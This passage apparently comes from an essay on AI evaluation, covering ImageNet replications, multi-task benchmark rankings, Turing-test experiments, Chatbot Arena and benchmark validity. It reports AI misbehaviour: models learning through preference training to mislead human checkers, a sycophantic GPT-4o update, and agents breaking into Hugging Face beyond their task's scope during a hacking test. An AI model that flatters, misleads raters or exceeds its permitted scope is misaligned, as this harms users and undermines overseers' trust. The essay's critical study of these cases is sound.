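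Developers also choose from a narrower range of models than they seem to. They train networks in similar ways on the same data and discard any that don't fit those data, so they never try most of the strange models that would happen to do well on one particular test. Similar models also make similar mistakes, which makes comparisons less noisy. If two models are each right on 80 per cent of 10,000 images and their mistakes are unrelated, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.57 points. If one is right and the other wrong on only 5 per cent of the images, the standard error is 0.22 points.

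Recht and colleagues had little evidence to favour either explanation. The Kaggle results suggest that similarity between models is only part of the explanation, because contestants there used many kinds of model. Both explanations also depend on how researchers happened to behave. A developer determined to raise a score by any means could behave differently, which is the adversarial case of Goodhart's law.

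### A dataset made to be different

Recht and colleagues collected images as similar to the old ones as they could manage. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible, but kept its scale of 1,000 categories with about 1,000 images each. ImageNet includes 147 categories of dog, and people checked its labels. ImageNot's categories are arbitrary nouns that ImageNet lacks, such as "cleats". A program picked its images from the web by their captions, so many of the labels are wrong.

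Salaudeen and Hardt took nine network designs that had marked advances on ImageNet, starting with AlexNet, and trained each from scratch on the new dataset, ImageNot. They set the same fixed tuning budget for every design in advance, so that they could not keep tuning a model until it reached its expected rank. The best accuracy was about 60 per cent, compared with 85 on ImageNet. Yet the nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and the correlation between their relative improvements on the two datasets was 0.99. Salaudeen and Hardt infer that researchers could have recognised the same advances if they had competed on ImageNot instead. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* adds that ImageNet rankings also stay much the same under different scoring rules, although roughly a fifth of the images have more than one plausible label.

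This is good evidence that the winning designs did not win because of ImageNet's quirks, but it is not evidence that a benchmark score measures ability, and Salaudeen and Hardt warn against reading it that way. Claims that a machine has reached human level rely on the score, so stable rankings can't support them.

The statistician David Donoho gives competition only part of the credit for the field's progress. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, he argues that research speeds up when people share their data, share code that others can run immediately, and work on common challenges with public scores. Anyone can then easily reproduce the best result and start improving it. If Donoho is right, some of the success that Hardt attributes to benchmarks came from sharing, which doesn't require rankings. Leaderboards should also help less when developers keep their data and code secret, as many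 who build language models now do.

### Methods that nobody entered

Stable rankings show that a benchmark identifies the better methods among those people enter, but they give no evidence about methods nobody entered. Salaudeen and Hardt chose their nine designs for their influence, which they judged partly by whether popular code libraries included them. A design that would have done well on ImageNot but failed on ImageNet is very unlikely to have been among them. Recht and colleagues did test a few methods from before deep learning, which stayed near the bottom on the new images, but those methods had also been entered and had lost. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that the choice of tasks can unfairly favour some kinds of model over others.

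ImageNot also matched ImageNet in size, whereas neural networks overtook support vector machines only when data and computing power grew. Salaudeen and Hardt themselves cite a study in which ImageNet rankings did not carry over cleanly to some smaller, older datasets. Rankings may therefore hold up better when the subject or labels change than when the scale changes, which is the change that worries Lotfi and colleagues. Even when the rankings are correct, researchers may be comparing too few kinds of model.

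### When the tasks disagree

Hardt does not extend his defence to the benchmarks that language model developers now use. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers AI benchmarks fundamentally broken, though fixable. ImageNet's competition ranked models on a single task. Because a language model can attempt almost any task, evaluators now combine results from many tasks into one ranking, but models that do well on some tasks do badly on others.

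Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a multi-task benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can always satisfy three modest conditions. If every voter prefers A to B, the result must put A above B. No single voter may dictate the result. The order of A and B must depend only on how voters rank those two. Benchmarks that rank models by their share of head-to-head wins break the last condition.

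Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, which a fourth model, D, then joins.

| Number of tasks | Order before D joins | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Models A, B and C compete on nine tasks, and a model earns one win each time it beats another on a task. A and B tie with 10 wins each, and C has 7. A fourth model, D, is then added. It loses to B on all nine tasks but beats A on three, so B gains nine wins and A gains only six. B now leads A by 19 to 16, although the order of A and B on each task has not changed.

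The same thing happens with real models. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, used HELM results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, with measures instead of tasks as the voters. On world history, they ranked 15 models by their average place for accuracy, speed and brevity. Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added a version of Llama-2 that was less accurate than any of the 15. It was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, it pushed only Claude-3-Opus down the speed ranking. Claude-3-Opus fell to fifth overall, behind GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

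Averaging the raw scores avoids this problem, because a new model can't change another model's average. But a task then has more influence on the average if its scores are more spread out. For example, replacing half of a task's answer key with random answers would shrink the gaps between models on that task by about half. The task would then have about half as much influence, even though it would still rank the models in the same order.

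Zhang and Hardt measured how far irrelevant changes of these kinds could reorder the models in 18 benchmarks. The more the tasks in a benchmark differed in how they ranked the models, the less stable its overall ranking was. A benchmark made of one task copied many times would be perfectly stable but no broader than the single task. This is awkward for critics of lopsided ability as well as for defenders of benchmarks, because testing more kinds of intelligence, an obvious remedy for lopsidedness, tends to make the overall ranking less stable.

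Arrow's theorem covers every conceivable set of rankings, but real rankings can be more orderly. Sometimes the models can be arranged along a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it, much as a voter might rank parties on a left-right scale. Gordienko and colleagues show that simple majority comparisons then give a consistent order, and that adding a new model doesn't change this order if the new model fits the line too. In their data, this arrangement was possible for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, or about 41 per cent.

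Some of the disagreement between tasks also comes from unequal preparation. ImageNet's entrants learnt from the same training images, but language models learn from different and often secret collections of text. A worse model may therefore have trained on more text resembling a test's questions, even without contamination. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) gave 61 models the same preparation for each of 24 benchmarks by training them on that benchmark's own examples before testing them. The average agreement between two benchmarks rose from 0.51 to 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. This means that two benchmarks agreed about which of two models was better roughly 87 per cent of the time, up from 76.

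Equal practice therefore restores much of the stability that Hardt values. But it ranks models by how well they do after extra training, which may not help a customer who will use them without it. The models were also small, with at most about 14 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice questions in text. Agreement between such tests doesn't show that the same ranking would hold for reading maps or handling objects.

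Finally, Hardt worries that evaluators will run out of ways to test models whose knowledge exceeds their own. Evaluators can use other models to judge the answers, but those judges are biased. They can correct for the bias with a few answers that people have checked. But when the new model is at least as good as its judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of checked answers would.

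### What predicting text requires

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a passage. It gives every possible word a probability, and training adjusts the model to make the word that actually came next more probable. Nobody has to label the text first, so developers can train on almost anything people have written.

Defenders of language argue that predicting words can require broad knowledge. Grammar and stock phrases are enough to predict many words, but others depend on chemistry, the law, or what a character in a story wants, because people have written about all of these. As a model masters grammar, more of its remaining errors come from the subject matter, so further improvement requires knowledge and perhaps reasoning. The same training then produces both fluency and knowledge, so developers don't have to choose between them. Defenders can also point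 out that a single model now translates, summarises and answers questions on request, whereas researchers used to build a separate system for each task. Moor argued that a judge can examine many abilities through conversation, and this defence goes further by suggesting how a machine could acquire them.

But this training rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. A perfect predictor of Turing's paper, for example, would reproduce the witness's addition error. The training also gives little reward for rarely used skills. Few words in ordinary text are answers to sums, so a model that learns to add will barely improve its average prediction, and a developer who watched only that average could easily miss the new skill.

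Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that models that predict text better also tend to have wider skills. They measured how well the same 61 models predicted newly collected text from encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site. For the models as released, the prediction ranking agreed only modestly with the benchmark rankings, at 0.47 on the scale above. Many researchers had avoided using prediction as a test because of mismatches like this. After the models had equal practice on the benchmarks, agreement rose to 0.73, and the better predictors were usually better at mathematics and medical questions too.

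However, the models trained with more computation also tended to do better on the benchmarks, so the agreement doesn't prove that learning to predict text produced the other skills. The tasks were also all in text, and only experiments on transfer can show how far the skills extend beyond it.

### Has language already led to general intelligence?

The boldest defence of pursuing language is that it has already produced general intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026) that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, and they start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think we can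 recognise clear cases. A person has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at arithmetic.

Chen and colleagues, like Kaas, ask for the kind of evidence we accept from other people. Johnson describes their three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, for which they cite a Turing test where judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert level includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. OpenAI's system has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is some evidence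 for the third level too, at least in mathematics.

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin uses the look-up table to argue that behaviour is only evidence of intelligence and can't define it. The strength of that evidence depends on what else we know. A glance is enough to recognise fruit in a shop, but not once we learn that many people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, knowing that engineers built a machine to produce human-like answers should make us slower to infer intelligence from those answers.

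This is close to Goodhart's law, and it is a good reason to distrust a verdict based on pleasant conversation. It is a weaker reason to distrust one based on a correct proof of a new theorem, which is much harder to fake. Maudlin also cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being impossibly large, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

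Chen and colleagues call it an anthropocentric bias to demand physical skills, because we would think an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio. In a more damaging reply, another commenter, Daniel Story, points out that they defined general intelligence by what humans can do, and some human cognitive tasks involve controlling movement. The alien might be intelligent without being generally intelligent in that sense. Story seems to be right that their standard shifts. If tasks that need a body don't count, the conclusion that training on text was enough is partly built into the definition, and it can't reassure critics such as Crosby, who think AI research neglected those very tasks.

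Chen and colleagues also deny that intelligence requires independent goals. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner replies that a generally intelligent system may need to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt as it pursues them, and that the comparison doesn't address this.

Chen and colleagues treat the speed of learning similarly. A child learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs, but they say that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who took a year. Elisa Freschi answers that the gap is so large that children must be learning in a different way. The chess comparison works if the question is how well a system performs now. But if general intelligence includes the ability to learn an unfamiliar skill from a few examples, the slower learner has less of it, and a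 test of skills both players have already mastered would not reveal the difference.

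## Did developers optimise for human-like fluency?

Both critics and defenders of fluency as a target for AI assume that developers aimed at it. Few researchers ever tried to pass the Turing test, but the developers of language models may have pursued something similar by training their models on human writing and then on people's opinions of the models' answers.

### Three training signals

A language model first learns to predict the next word of human text. Training lowers the average penalty for poor predictions, which is called the loss and equals

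H(human text) + D(human text, model).

H is the unpredictability of human writing, which training cannot reduce. D measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of human writing. D is zero only if the model would produce each text exactly as often as people do, in which case no judge could tell its writing from theirs. A perfect imitator would therefore get the best possible score, even though nobody judges the model's writing during this training.

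A nearly perfect score guarantees much less than a perfect one. Suppose a judge sees one passage, which is equally likely to come from a person or a model. If D for the whole passage is 0.02, Pinsker's inequality implies that the judge can be right at most 55 per cent of the time. But D adds up over a text, so if it is 0.02 for each word, it reaches 2 after 100 words, and the inequality no longer limits the judge's accuracy. A model can therefore predict words very well on average and still be recognisable as a model in a long conversation.

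Next-word prediction also targets imitation in general rather than fluency, so a perfect predictor would continue a clumsy forum post clumsily. The target doesn't fully describe the resulting system, either. Rapaport compares saying that a language model predicts the next word to saying that a person writing an essay is firing neurons, which is true but omits that the person is writing an essay.

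Developers then usually train the model on people's preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and say which is better, and the model learns to produce the kind of answer they prefer. Turing's imitation game had a human judge too, but that judge had to say which answers came from a person. Developers also train their chatbots to say that they are AI systems, which would reveal them to Turing's judge. Preference training therefore pushes a model towards fluency but often away from passing as human.

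Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programs that must pass a set of tests. Software gives the reward, so a right answer can earn full marks even if the working is badly written. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method almost exclusively to train R1-Zero, a model it described in early 2025. The model became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. When DeepSeek added a separate reward for keeping to one language, the reasoning became more readable but performance fell slightly.

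Prediction is the only training signal on which a model scores best by being human-like, and developers mostly use it to give a model general knowledge and skill before the other training begins. They seldom publish how much effort they put into each kind of training, so outsiders must infer their aims from how the models behave and what developers advertise.

### The test that GPT-4.5 passed

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes the experiments in which GPT-4.5 passed. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, and had five minutes to decide which was the person. Many earlier experiments had given the interrogator only one conversation partner, which is easier for the machine because the interrogator can't compare it with a real person. In three-party tests of older language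 models, interrogators had spotted the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The median conversation had eight messages and lasted just over four minutes.

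The language models received one of two prompts. The plain prompt explained the game, supplied some recent news and told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The old chatbot ELIZA served as a check that the interrogators were paying attention. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the AI system for the human.

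| System | Prompt | Students | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Plain | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Plain | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Plain | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, although the model had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with either prompt. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable system. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic. A developer who used this test to choose between models could easily have picked the less capable one.

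Few interrogators asked the kind of question Turing had imagined. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. As at the Loebner Prize, ignorance was a sign that a witness was human, and interrogators who judged a witness human because it didn't know something tended to be right.

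Jones and Bergen deny that the models passed through tricks alone. They argue that a trick might help a model avoid an obvious mistake, but to pass, the model must seem more human than the real person in half the games. This isn't quite convincing, because the human witnesses had no instructions to play a character, and someone being themselves may look less like the interrogator's idea of a human than a model prompted to write casually and use slang. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old. A perfect imitator would win only half its games, so a score of 73 per cent means that GPT-4.5 fitted the interrogators' expectations better than people did.

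### Was the pass a goal or a by-product?

GPT-4.5's need for a persona suggests that passing the Turing test was a by-product of its training. If OpenAI had trained it to seem like an ordinary person, an instruction to convince the interrogator should have been enough. Bergen comments in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that would take. Jones and Bergen worked that out for them, so in this case the people running the test were the ones who optimised for it. They tried five prompts on seven language models and kept the persona and the two models that did best.

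On the other hand, GPT-4.5 could play the persona only because it had learnt from an enormous amount of human writing, including plenty of slang. Learning to predict this writing enabled it to imitate many kinds of people, and later training made it a polite assistant by default. Jones and Bergen point out that developers could train a model to behave like the persona without any prompt. Any company that wanted a chatbot to pass the Turing test could therefore probably have built one, so the standard products' failure to pass is stronger evidence that their developers weren't aiming for it.

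### Longer games and harder imitations

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games, which had almost three times as many messages. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators judged GPT-5 to be the human in 59 per cent of games, Llama in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. These interrogators all came from Prolific, and in the five-minute games Prolific interrogators had judged Llama to be the human 65 per cent of the time and ELIZA 27 per cent. The extra time may therefore have helped a little against Llama and ELIZA, but interrogators still did no better than chance against GPT-5 or Llama.

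Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail in Finnish because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from and everyday speech differs a lot from the written language. To reduce the experimenter's influence on the result, they gave ChatGPT 5.2 the game description that the human players received and asked it to write its own role prompt. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the judges' 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

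This is weaker evidence of a pass than it may seem. With so few games, the judges would have had to be right about two-thirds of the time for the result to differ significantly from chance. The experimenters also told the model to match the length of the human's answers. But the model wrote its own role, so Bergen's doubt about whether models can work out how to seem human may already be out of date for newer models.

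The Finnish judges also did worst when they relied on the quality of the language, and were wrong more often than right when they took colloquial Finnish or a missing comma as a sign of a person. They did better when they asked about personal experiences or tested known weaknesses of language models. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier game among rock climbers, in which a model had mastered the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In Jones and Bergen's games, however, questions about human experience were among the least useful. Such questions may have worked better among climbers because they know what a climber would say about fear, whereas strangers have only a general idea of what a person would say about a topic like the weather.

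Other variants gave mixed results. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people shown a real group discussion and one written by a language model picked the real one 61 per cent of the time. In *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues built a system to impersonate one of themselves, using ten years of that person's private messages. Friends and colleagues took it for the real person in 7 of 10 rounds against a human impersonator. When it faced the real person, they identified the person in 13 of 20 rounds. Neither of the results from these rounds differs reliably from chance. This project explicitly aimed to imitate a human, but its builders were university researchers and they were imitating one particular person.

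### What a pass shows

Rapaport thinks we learn at least as much about the judge as about the machine from a pass, and compares passing to winning a television cooking contest. A judge who hates blue cheese may mark down a dish that everyone else would love. A machine passes if the judge responds to its words in the right way, and there is no independent standard of intelligence to check the judge's response against.

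Rapaport therefore separates credulous judges, who chat as they would with anyone, from incredulous ones, who know what intelligence is supposed to involve and look for gaps. Language models have clearly passed with credulous judges, but Rapaport argues that they still fail with incredulous ones, and lists 18 things an intelligent system should be able to do. These include making its own plans, caring about truth and keeping a model of the world. Some items are already out of date, since AI agents now carry out long tasks that require planning. Rapaport admits that models improve almost daily, but the distinction between the two kinds of judge holds even if the list does not.

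In 1952 Turing said that the jury in his test "should not be expert about machines". *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that several speakers at a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of his paper thought this was a mistake. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that he had overestimated people and that they are very easy to fool. Gary Marcus argued that society is betting huge sums on the arrival of human-level AI partly because language models arguably do pass the test. If so, the test could influence investment even though no developer trains for it. But Marcus's remark is a conjecture about investors, who also have sales figures and benchmark scores to impress them.

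Rapaport also points out that people judge AI systems whenever they use them. Someone who accepts the AI summary above a list of search results treats it as equal to a knowledgeable person's answer, usually without checking it. Most of these users are credulous, and developers collect millions of their opinions.

### Preference ratings

The best-known preference rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, so that a model with rating R₁ should beat one with rating R₂ with probability

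1 / (1 + 10^((R₂−R₁)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the votes. This measure is the closest in common use to Turing's test. An ordinary person asks whatever they like, compares two written answers and gives a verdict that isn't checked against an answer key. But both answers come from machines, and imitating a human helps a model only if voters like it.

Several studies have found that voters and raters respond to things other than quality. Length is the easiest to measure. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that much of the improvement in reward during preference training came from longer answers, and that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the benefit. In 2024, Chatbot Arena estimated how much length and formatting affected its votes and adjusted its ratings. Length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold type. After the adjustment,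 two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Such an adjustment can go too far, since a longer answer may be better because it contains more.

A confident tone is more worrying, because it can hide mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo asked models to write more or less assertively. Paid raters missed more of the factual errors in the assertive answers than careful checkers did. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues examined the effect of training a model on such judgements. They gave people a few minutes to check its answers to reading questions and programming problems. People approved more answers after the model had preference training, but the answers were correct no more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers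 rose by 24 per cent on the reading questions and 18 per cent on the programming problems.

This is an almost pure case of lost validity, since approval rose and correctness did not. Fluency also matters most here, because the model had learnt to present wrong answers more persuasively. But the raters were short of time and the tasks were hard to check. Preference training probably does much less damage where people can easily see whether an answer works, such as when they ask for a recipe in metric units.

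### Private testing and Llama 4

High Chatbot Arena ratings bring publicity, so developers have a reason to study the site's voters. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, from April 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that the site had let a few companies test many unreleased models in private and publish only the results they liked. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received about 30 per cent.

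Private testing can raise a rating in two ways, the simpler of which is luck. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance moves each one's rating up or down with a standard deviation of ten points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. This is regressional Goodhart, and it is fairly harmless, because a 20-point lead means winning only 53 per cent of votes and new votes after the release will gradually remove it.

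The other way is to learn what voters like, and new votes won't remove that advantage. Singh and colleagues tested this by training a model on different amounts of data from the site. With the most data, its win rate on a test built from similar requests rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not improve. The extra data therefore made the model better at pleasing these voters but not more knowledgeable. LMArena disputed parts of the study and said any developer could submit as many models as it wanted.

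Meta went as far as adapting a version of Llama 4 Maverick to the tastes of leaderboard voters. When it announced the model in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417, which put the model second on LMArena's leaderboard. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" whose answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. When LMArena later ranked the version that the public could download, it came about 32nd. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

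Meta plainly optimised for preference ratings here, and this is adversarial Goodhart because it misled the people who relied on the leaderboard. However, Meta released a different model to the public. It seems to have wanted the chatty version only for its rating, so the episode is poor evidence that the leaderboard determined what Meta thought a good model was.

### Training on approval

In the same month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were then talking to. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas, a behaviour usually called sycophancy. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the results of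 its standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had looked good.

At least one leading developer, OpenAI, trained directly on the approval of ordinary users, and the approval rating did not reveal the harm. OpenAI treated the result as a fault and reversed it, despite the embarrassment. The problem had little to do with fluency, because the model wrote equally well before and after the update. The extra reward went to agreement and praise, which a fluent model can produce in any amount.

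In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) attributes sycophancy, overconfident wrong answers and cheating to developers pushing their models hard towards imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement, task completion and benchmark scores. He warns that social media companies did lasting harm by chasing a few narrow measures in the same way. He also suspects that each new round of training on a narrow task distorts the whole model, because developers adjust all its weights instead of building a separate system for the task. He calls the result "distorted intelligence" but admits that nobody can know for sure whether this happens.

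Acemoglu's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. One agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that this was outside the scope of its task, but added that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it. The example supports Acemoglu's complaint about rewarding task completion. It doesn't support the claim that developers overvalue fluency or approval, because nobody would have liked what the agents did. If anything, it suggests that moving from human judges to checkable tasks replaces one kind of failure with another.

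Acemoglu wants developers to use simpler measures that are harder to cheat, and to confine models to clearly defined areas such as legal work. Hayes and Ford, who liked specialised systems, would have approved. But confining models this way would not suit anyone who complains that AI has become too narrow.

### What developers advertise

The results that companies choose to put in their launch announcements give some indication of what they want a model to be known for. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They found 231 different benchmarks and ranked them by how many developers and releases used each one.

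None of the 15 most popular benchmarks measures conversation or human likeness. The top three are AIME 2025, which uses questions from an American mathematics competition for school students; GPQA Diamond, which has very hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology; and LiveCodeBench, which tests programming. Ten of the 15 involve mathematics at least in part, and three test coding. IF-Eval comes closest to testing language. It checks whether a model follows instructions, such as to write more than a certain number of words. The 15 also include a translated version of MMLU, but it tests knowledge in other languages.

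The change began before 2025. Baack and colleagues write that the designers of MMLU thought earlier tests of language models had concentrated on linguistic skill, so in 2020 they set out to test knowledge instead. Later benchmarks put more emphasis on reasoning, and their designers looked for questions that a model could not answer by searching the web. Linguistic skill had been a target of benchmarks for language research, but it stopped being the main one at about the time models became fluent.

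During 2025 the mix of tests changed again, away from answering questions and towards completing tasks, though one year is too short to establish a long-term trend. Announcements increasingly mentioned tests of agents, including tests of planning and of the use of software tools. All 12 planning benchmarks in the collection were new that year. The share of announcements with tests of mathematics, coding or general reasoning fell, though these tests remained the most common overall.

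Baack and colleagues found that 63 per cent of the benchmarks each appeared in only one company's announcements, which makes comparison difficult. Developers also often described the same test differently from one release to the next, and only 54 per cent of the announcements that mentioned LiveCodeBench presented it as a test of coding. Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks now serve largely as marketing. If that is right, the list is better evidence of what companies think will impress customers than of how they train their models.

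The list is evidence against the claim that developers openly pursue human-like conversation, because a company that was proud of this goal would presumably say so. It is weaker evidence about goals that companies don't publicise. The thumbs-up reward that made GPT-4o worse would not have appeared in any table of benchmark results, and a company can keep training on its users' approval without saying so.

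## Do rising scores still reflect rising ability?

The benchmarks that developers now advertise mostly test mathematics, programming and knowledge, and their scores have risen quickly. Some of the rise could come from contamination or cheating instead of ability, and some benchmarks may never have measured much. Replications from the ImageNet era found that reusing a test did little damage, but they are weaker evidence about language models, whose training data is mostly secret.

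### How designers build benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for "benchmark" together with "language model" or "LLM", which left 2,189. A small language model screened out most of the irrelevant ones. A team of 29 experts then checked the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445. For each paper, an expert answered a fixed list of questions about the ability the designers wanted to measure, the tasks and scoring rule they chose, and the claims they made.

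About 78 per cent of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, and 43 per cent reused data from earlier benchmarks. Just over half (53 per cent) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

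One of their examples is the AIME mathematics competition. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well it would handle large numbers.

Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, more favourably, calling it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. But models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data. The score is also weaker evidence of "logical reasoning", which people often take it to measure, because the problems also test reading and arithmetic.

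The percentages are less exact than they look. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, the two reviewers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference. A test may still be good even if its designer gives no justification for it.

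Even so, many benchmarks seem to have had less validity to lose than their names suggest.

### When the top scores converge

A benchmark can also stop being informative because the best models all do equally well on it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this saturation in 60 text benchmarks, which they drew mainly from developers' own reports and widely cited papers. They take the gap between the best score and the fifth-best, divide it by the standard error of that gap to get R, and calculate

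saturation = exp(−R²).

The result is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more).

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. A standard error normally shrinks as the number of questions grows, but they replaced that number with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. If the best model gets 92 per cent on a 1,000-question benchmark and the fifth-best gets 90, their method gives a saturation of 0.93, which is very high, while the usual standard error gives 0.09, which is low. When they tried the usual version on their own data, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation hardly changed, but only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories. Their ranking is therefore much better supported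 than their count of saturated benchmarks.

The index also doesn't check whether scores are near the maximum. Five models bunched together at 20 per cent would count as saturating a benchmark, although they would have plenty of room to improve.

The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose from 43 per cent among those less than two years old to 55 per cent among those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant on its own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, likewise states that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping test questions private helps prevent saturation, but only four of their benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence against secrecy.

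When every leading model gets nearly everything right on a valid test, the models may simply have mastered the task. But a saturated test can hide real improvement, because a model that has become much more capable has almost no points left to gain. Critics of benchmarks usually worry about a different error, in which contamination makes a model look better than it is.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

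The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified suffered from several of these problems at once. Researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, and each is based on a user's fault report or change request that programmers had already dealt with. The model gets the report or request and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write its own fix. Automatic tests, which the model can't see, then check that the fix works and that nothing else has broken.

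Some of these tests were unfair or unreliable, so in 2024 OpenAI had expert engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to each problem, and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon routinely reported scores on it when they launched a model.

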